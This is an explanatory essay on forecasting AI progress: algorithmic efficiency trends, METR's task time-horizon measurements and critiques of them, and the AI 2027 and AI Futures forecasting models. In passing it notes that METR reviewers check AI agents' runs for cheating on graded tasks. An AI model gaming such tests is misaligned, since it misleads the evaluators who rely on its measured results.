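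Scher's estimate is for matching a level of ability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a big gain in efficiency even though the larger model has to be trained first.

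Anson Ho's best guess, in an article for Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess might change from day to day, and he finds it hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, though their designs aren't very different. A direct comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, suggests an improvement of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

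### Why the two trends can't simply be multiplied

Forecasters often extend the trends in compute and efficiency separately and multiply the results. That overstates future progress if efficiency gains depend on larger runs and those runs stop growing as fast. Suppose that compute has grown fourfold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, and that larger runs were the only reason efficiency improved. Then

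gain in efficiency = (growth in compute)^0.72

because 4^0.72 is about 2.7. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency will grow only 1.6-fold. Effective compute will rise about 390-fold in five years, while a forecaster who treated the trends as independent would have predicted 4,600-fold. If compute stops growing, so will efficiency. This is an extreme case, since some improvements help at every scale.

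Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the real effect using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which extrapolated to 2025. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rises 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

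Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger Transformers of one improved design. Compared with an LSTM, efficiency grows 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models get larger. Efficiency doesn't grow when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because the improved design is twice as efficient at every size.

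A forecaster should therefore measure progress from the methods that the threshold assumes. Cotra's thresholds assume 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't bring those thresholds closer. Gundlach's experiments imply a gain of only 2.85-fold between 2019 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, about what Cotra projected. The speedrun suggests 6.8-fold over the same four years. Neither number includes gains from better data or post-training, so progress relative to 2020 methods was probably faster than Cotra expected, though by less than the LSTM comparison suggests.

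Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress, but thinks the effect is small for AI companies' own figures. He guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The second model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2025 methods, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

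The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. This is a good reply if companies measure progress this way, but they haven't published the numbers, and Davidson asks them to. The reply doesn't hold for public estimates that compare methods a decade apart. It also doesn't show whether researchers would keep finding equally good methods if training runs stopped growing. Forethought suggests that larger runs make some improvements easier to notice, so progress could slow without them. But larger runs could also lead to better improvements than any found so far, so past rates are a weaker guide to future progress, which could be slower or faster.

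### Five years at a low and a high rate

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, it will be about 3,100 times larger in five years. If efficiency grows independently, effective compute will have grown over the same period as follows.

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency after five years | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (speedrun) | 10-fold | 33,000-fold |
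| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 140-fold | 450,000-fold |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's personal best guess) | 100,000-fold | 310 million-fold |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of almost 10,000, about as much as training compute has grown since 2020. At the lowest rate, effective compute would take more than four additional years to reach the highest result.

The choice of rate also determines whether a run costing 1 percent of US output would pass the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. With fourfold growth, that run would use about 4.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in early 2032. Matching that median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, would require algorithms about 6,700 times more efficient than in 2020, or a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. Algorithms would be only about 280 times more efficient at the speedrun's 1.6-fold a year, but about 150,000 times more efficient at Ho and colleagues'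 2.7-fold.

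## METR's measurements of task time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, rather than the training compute and algorithmic efficiency that went into it. A forecaster who uses it therefore doesn't have to guess how much ability a given amount of effective compute will produce. *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's later model both build on this measure.

### From human times to a curve

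METR uses tasks that a program can grade. Version 1.1 of its test suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest amount to looking up a fact. A longer one, speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

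METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people usually attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR advises thinking of this length as the time a new hire would need, since somebody who already knew the project would probably be faster.

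Each AI agent gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in minutes. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a probability of 50 percent the left side is zero, so

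50 percent time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β) minutes

If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80 percent time horizon of 26 minutes, about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, and a 99 percent time horizon of 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

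METR publishes 80 percent horizons, but it derives them from a fitted curve, which is determined by two numbers, rather than measuring them separately. If a new model does better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80 percent horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought".

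The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The difficulty of a particular task for an AI therefore depends on a lot besides how long it takes a human.

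### Doubling times from 2025 to November 2026

METR's first paper, in March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but there were only a handful of models to judge by.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks that determined those first results mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 of the task suite increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*) and dropped some flawed tasks. With the new suite, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023.

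The models caught up with the longer tasks within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't do to estimate the model's curve precisely, and the newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein.

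In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an expanded test with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On the old and new tasks together, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The longest time horizon a year earlier was about five hours, so it has since doubled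 three times. That pace is much closer to the recent doubling times than to the seven-month one, though the five-hour and one-week figures come from different sets of tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Still, the researchers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", so the bar was presumably lower than real usefulness. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

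Reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference, since it works best where a program can check the answers. No program can check the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes the part of AI progress that is easiest both to train for and to measure.

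### Lengths that nobody timed

METR had no usable human time for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours.

The point where the best models' curves cross 50 percent depends largely on the long tasks. When METR gives such a model a time horizon of 12 hours, the success rates are measured, but many of the human completion times are estimates. Better data would be expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, even if nobody failed and had to be replaced.

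The small number of tasks was already a problem in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a post by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for that year's models, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said openly that it was training its coding models for such skills. The post doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, since developers have other reasons to want those skills. But if companies focus on the kinds of work METR tests, time horizons will grow faster on that work than on other work.

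### Two checks of the statistics

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it is based on two people's times or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these times and calculated how the time horizons and doubling times changed.

The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because multiplying all the task lengths by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift forecast dates by about four months at the latest rate or eight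 months at the original one.

METR averages only the successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, so it probably underestimates the length of tasks that most people fail. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. At the latest growth rate, that brings a forecast forward by at most two months.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because only METR has the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested.

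In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and fitted one spline to the results of 26 models.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To test the curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this five times. It was more accurate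 than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used.

This changes the estimates for older models more than those for current ones. Most of the improvement is for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and the different curves nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth, since the fitting doesn't use release dates.

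The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how the curve continues beyond that. If it flattens again between a working week and a working month, models that can do week-long tasks will soon do month-long ones, but if it steepens there, the same doubling could take much longer than past ones. The straight line can't be used to predict either change. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to month-long tasks assumes that the curve stays about as steep as it was between 30 minutes and 30 hours.

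The data also leave future growth uncertain. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

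### Success on work that people really delegate

METR has openly listed the ways its tasks differ from ordinary jobs, and Nathan Witkin quotes the list in his critique for Transformer, *Against the METR graph*. A program has to be able to score each answer, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. None of the tasks involve other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. In METR's follow-up research, AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it.

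Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not be a good guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 how its models did on tasks that its employees delegated to them. Without help, the models completed 46 percent of the tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If METR's trend carried over to these tasks, the success rate should have been far higher. With the slope in the example above, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would succeed at about 90 percent of three-hour tasks.

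The rise from 23 to 46 percent since March is less disappointing. In METR's formula, it is a gain of 1.05 in the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Dividing by a slope of 0.6 gives 1.75 doublings in seven or eight months, or one every four to five months. That is not much slower than METR's own trend, though the slope was not estimated from these data. Employees' habits may also have changed. They may have delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the models, which would hide some of the progress, or learned to write better instructions, which would exaggerate it.

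Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. He compares the companies' 80 percent horizons on internal work with what the METR trend implies for the same models. Many recent models have no published METR result, so he uses METR horizons estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizon on internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times longer than either company's.

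Naam's largest ratios compare the companies' internal horizons with the field's estimated best 80 percent horizon on 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* forecast or the extrapolated METR trend.

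One of the three replies Naam records to his argument is that the ECI might not be the right measure to convert from. The conversion is indirect, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of the gap. If the same 12 minutes underlies the ratio of 33, the converted horizon for OpenAI's model is 6.6 hours. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's working week by five, as in the example above, gives 8 hours.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released much less, and METR's study of its research that month was heavily redacted. Such a lead could explain part of the 133 and the 177, which compare the best model anywhere with the models that OpenAI and Google use, but not the 33 or the 41, which compare like with like.

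The remaining reply is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible, which could matter a lot at 80 percent reliability. Suppose that no agent could complete 15 percent of the tasks, whatever their length, because of a missing password, for example, or an unworkable idea. A model would then have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With a slope of 0.6, this would cut the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, but the 50 percent horizon only to about two-thirds.

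OpenAI's numbers match what this reply predicts. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, which is around ten times the 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, compared with five times in the example above. Impossible tasks would also help explain how success on the longer tasks could double while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. But a model that makes careless mistakes on short tasks would produce the same pattern, and Naam thinks reliability is a real weakness of current AI. Moss gives another reason for caution, claiming in the paper's title that METR's 80 percent horizons are themselves off by an order of magnitude.

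The 50 percent horizons are a safer comparison. They are a working week on METR's tasks and about two hours at OpenAI, which is still a gap of nearly twentyfold, so Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do in an office. His claim that growth is slow is weaker, because it depends on 80 percent horizons over four months, and the success rates on longer tasks suggest that growth was not slow.

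### From 12 hours to a working year

Forecasts commonly use thresholds of a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a working month would take log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8, doublings, and reaching a working year would take 7.4. The table gives the date each threshold would be reached at each of METR's three doubling times.

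| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025) | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 131 days (January 2026) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Raising the threshold from month-long to year-long tasks delays the projected date by 25 months at the slowest rate and 13 months at the fastest. April 2028 appears in the table both for month-long tasks at the old rate and for year-long tasks at the new one, so two forecasters could agree on that date while expecting AI with very different capabilities.

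The slow rate already looks out of date. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in February 2027, but METR reported a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. A forecaster could still choose a slower rate for the coming years, for example because growth in compute is likely to slow.

The starting point matters more here than usual in such calculations. The two ends of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, are 3.6 doublings apart, about as many as separate a month from a year. Starting from 5.3 hours delays each date by four months at the fastest rate and eight at the slowest. Starting from 66 hours brings each date forward by nine months at the fastest rate and 17 at the slowest.

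The choice of tasks has a similar effect. A forecaster who cares about the kind of work that OpenAI's employees delegate could account for the twentyfold gap by raising the threshold by the same factor, which adds 4.3 doublings if the gap stays the same. The time horizon would then reach a working month between July 2028 at the fastest rate and October 2030 at the slowest, and a working year between August 2029 and December 2032.

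## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The forecast behind *AI 2027* extends METR's trend far beyond tasks that take a working year. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its programming in March 2027 and then the rest of its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. The post adds that readers could think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

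*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, and do it 30 times faster. The company could run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5 percent of its compute.

### Extending the trend to infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method starts from the 80 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had measured at 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months for the whole trend and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards.

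They disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. Lifland estimated six months for real work timed against the best engineers, but raised this to 10 years for METR's tasks and timings, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45 percent to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then

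time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

When d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T ÷ (1 − d). With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, this limit is 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
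|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's upper end) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |
| Infinite | – | Never | December 2028 |

Lifland's threshold comes more than two years after Jurkovic's if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months after it on the superexponential curve. On that curve, a threshold of 1,200 years of work is reached four months after a threshold of ten years.

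Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, in Lifland's version by a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025, rising to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. With these adjustments, both forecasters' medians were in 2027, and Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

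A more complex method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached the level of the best humans in 2026. The forecasters adjusted this date by hand, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They then estimated how long AI would take to acquire each ability it still needed to become a superhuman coder, such as working in large codebases or without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians for these steps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic had fairly good data on time horizons and costs, but estimated the other steps much less rigorously.

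This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic, while three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland had an overall median of 2030 and Jurkovic had one of 2028.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 the physicist titotal published a long critique of these models. The AI Futures Project replied in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

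One objection is that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after T ÷ (1 − d) months, regardless of the present time horizon. If AI in 2025 had managed only 15-nanosecond tasks, the formula would still have put that point in December 2028.

The group answered that a doubling time applies to a particular level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be 36 doublings behind, and its first doubling would take about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example well, but a forecaster who starts from the measured time horizon and doubling time still gets a date that depends mostly on d, which nobody has measured.

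Lifland later tried to estimate d by judging how hard successive doublings would be, without checking what his answers implied for the forecast. He got a d of about 0.93 by comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a d of 0.93 and after 15 months with a d of 0.7. The group chose a median d of 0.92 for its next model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly.

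titotal also ran the original model backwards and found that it didn't match the past. It implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speedup of √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the speedup above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, and never falls below 1.

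Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. That fix and other corrections, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

After the fix, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better, though the group admits that this was largely luck, since it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. The group also agrees that a good fit is weak evidence. Both titotal and, later, Moss found that curves that predict very different futures fit the same few data points.

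Another complaint was about a graph the team had shared widely, which showed time horizons rising towards the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. The curve was a simplified illustration, not the model's output, and the team later found a bug in it too. The team apologised, but pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central forecast, so comparing new AI systems with the curve had made the forecast look less successful than it was.

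titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a successful test behind it. The group replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of making the model, but it doesn't give the dates any more inductive support. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to the original forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

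### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

The group later thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent. It argues that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to explain how ordinary improvement could produce infinity. An AI starts a task with an advantage because it knows more, but a person makes faster progress and eventually overtakes it:

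time horizon = AI's head start ÷ (human progress per hour − AI progress per hour)

Suppose the AI's head start is worth 10 points and a person gains 5 points an hour. An AI that gains 4 points an hour has a time horizon of 10 hours, and one that gains 4.9 has a time horizon of 100 hours. If the AI gains 5, the person never catches up, so the time horizon is infinite.

The group also argues that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which people reuse throughout. An AI that has learned them well enough for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar argument about large, easy-to-check software tasks. AI can keep finding and fixing its own errors on these tasks, and the post judges that their time horizons are already growing superexponentially.

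A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, also a physicist, wasn't convinced, arguing that neither people nor AI systems progress in a straight line and that both eventually stop improving. A person who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career does only about 10 years of programming, so an AI that could reliably do 10-year tasks would already be superhuman. The reader thought the time horizon could pass 10 years with a constant doubling time and keep rising, much as chess engines have kept improving at a steady rate since they overtook people.

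The argument from infinity shows at most that the trend must bend upwards at some point. If it bends only after AI reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder, the dates based on a constant doubling time are the right ones. The group grants that this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to start earlier.

The faster growth since 2024 doesn't establish that a superexponential curve has begun. Kokotajlo leaned against that interpretation because other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thought a more likely explanation was a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't sustain.

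### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier methods. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This milestone is less demanding than a superhuman coder because an AI using 5 percent of the company's compute only has to match what the human programmers could do without AI.

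The time horizon still determines the threshold. A forecaster estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, extends METR's trend to that point, and works out how much effective compute it corresponds to. The model then simulates how long the company will take to reach that amount of compute.

In the simulation, AI takes over more coding tasks as effective compute rises. Tasks that still need people slow everything down, because fast AI work on one task can't do much to make up for slow human work on another. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but these also need compute, so even unlimited programmers would speed up research only so much. The value of the experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try and learning from the results. Experiments and taste together determine research effort, which improves the efficiency of the software,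 S:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

Dividing by S^β represents good ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software has become 100 times more efficient, the company needs ten times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Multiplying S by training compute gives the new effective compute, which allows AI to take over more coding tasks, and the cycle repeats.

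Some of the inputs come from data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The guesses include how quickly research taste improves and how much progress unlimited coding labour would bring. The threshold is also a judgement. Kokotajlo set it at a time horizon of three years, and Lifland at about 125 years. If the doubling time stayed at the 5.5 months they were then using, going from the lower threshold to the higher one would take two and a half years.

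The shape of the curve matters even more. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with a constant doubling time, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved to 2034, five years later. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the forecast was 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that changing the one for the curve's shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

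An Automated Coder isn't yet transformative AI, so a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly AI will advance after that point. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43 percent chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder. He raises this to 60 percent because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

### A model with eight parameters

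Kwa's own model doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ effective compute at which f is one half)

A larger v means that a given increase in effective compute automates more of the work. Kwa guesses that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026 and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At first, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

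Suppose AI could automate 40 percent of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 3. Reaching 99 percent raises the left side of the equation by 5, so effective compute must grow by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. If it grows 13-fold a year, AI reaches 99 percent in just under six years, in late 2031. If 1/v is 1.5 instead, AI gets there at the end of 2028, and if it is 4.2, in early 2034.

This shortcut leaves out both AI's growing help with research and the slower growth of compute that Kwa expects after 2029. His simulations include both, and their median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

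His results make it less likely that the early dates come from the larger model's complexity. But they aren't independent support for those dates, because he based his model on the larger one and took his parameter ranges partly from other forecasters' models. He also doubts that anyone can test his model on data from before 2026, since AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

### The revisions and their causes

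| Revision | Change in the forecast | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | New modelling of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | New METR data, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as anchors |
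| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI was already speeding up progress |

The December 2025 comparison uses Lifland's settings and the old milestone of a superhuman coder. The original model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with a constant doubling time, and the new model gave December 2031. About two of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments need. The remaining year came from new parameter values, including only 0.6 years from slower growth in measured time horizons.

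With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2030. He added about a year and a half to allow for mistakes he might have missed and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

New data mattered more in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. METR's new task suite showed faster growth, and the latest models continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If ten doublings remained and the doubling time stayed constant, Kokotajlo's change would shorten his timeline by 15 months.

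Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower threshold takes 1.6 (log₂ 3) fewer doublings to reach, which brings the date forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so up to a third of the change may have come from his new opinion about the threshold. The share is smaller on a superexponential curve, where the last doublings are the quickest.

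### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to set the threshold and preferred the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

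An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version,

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

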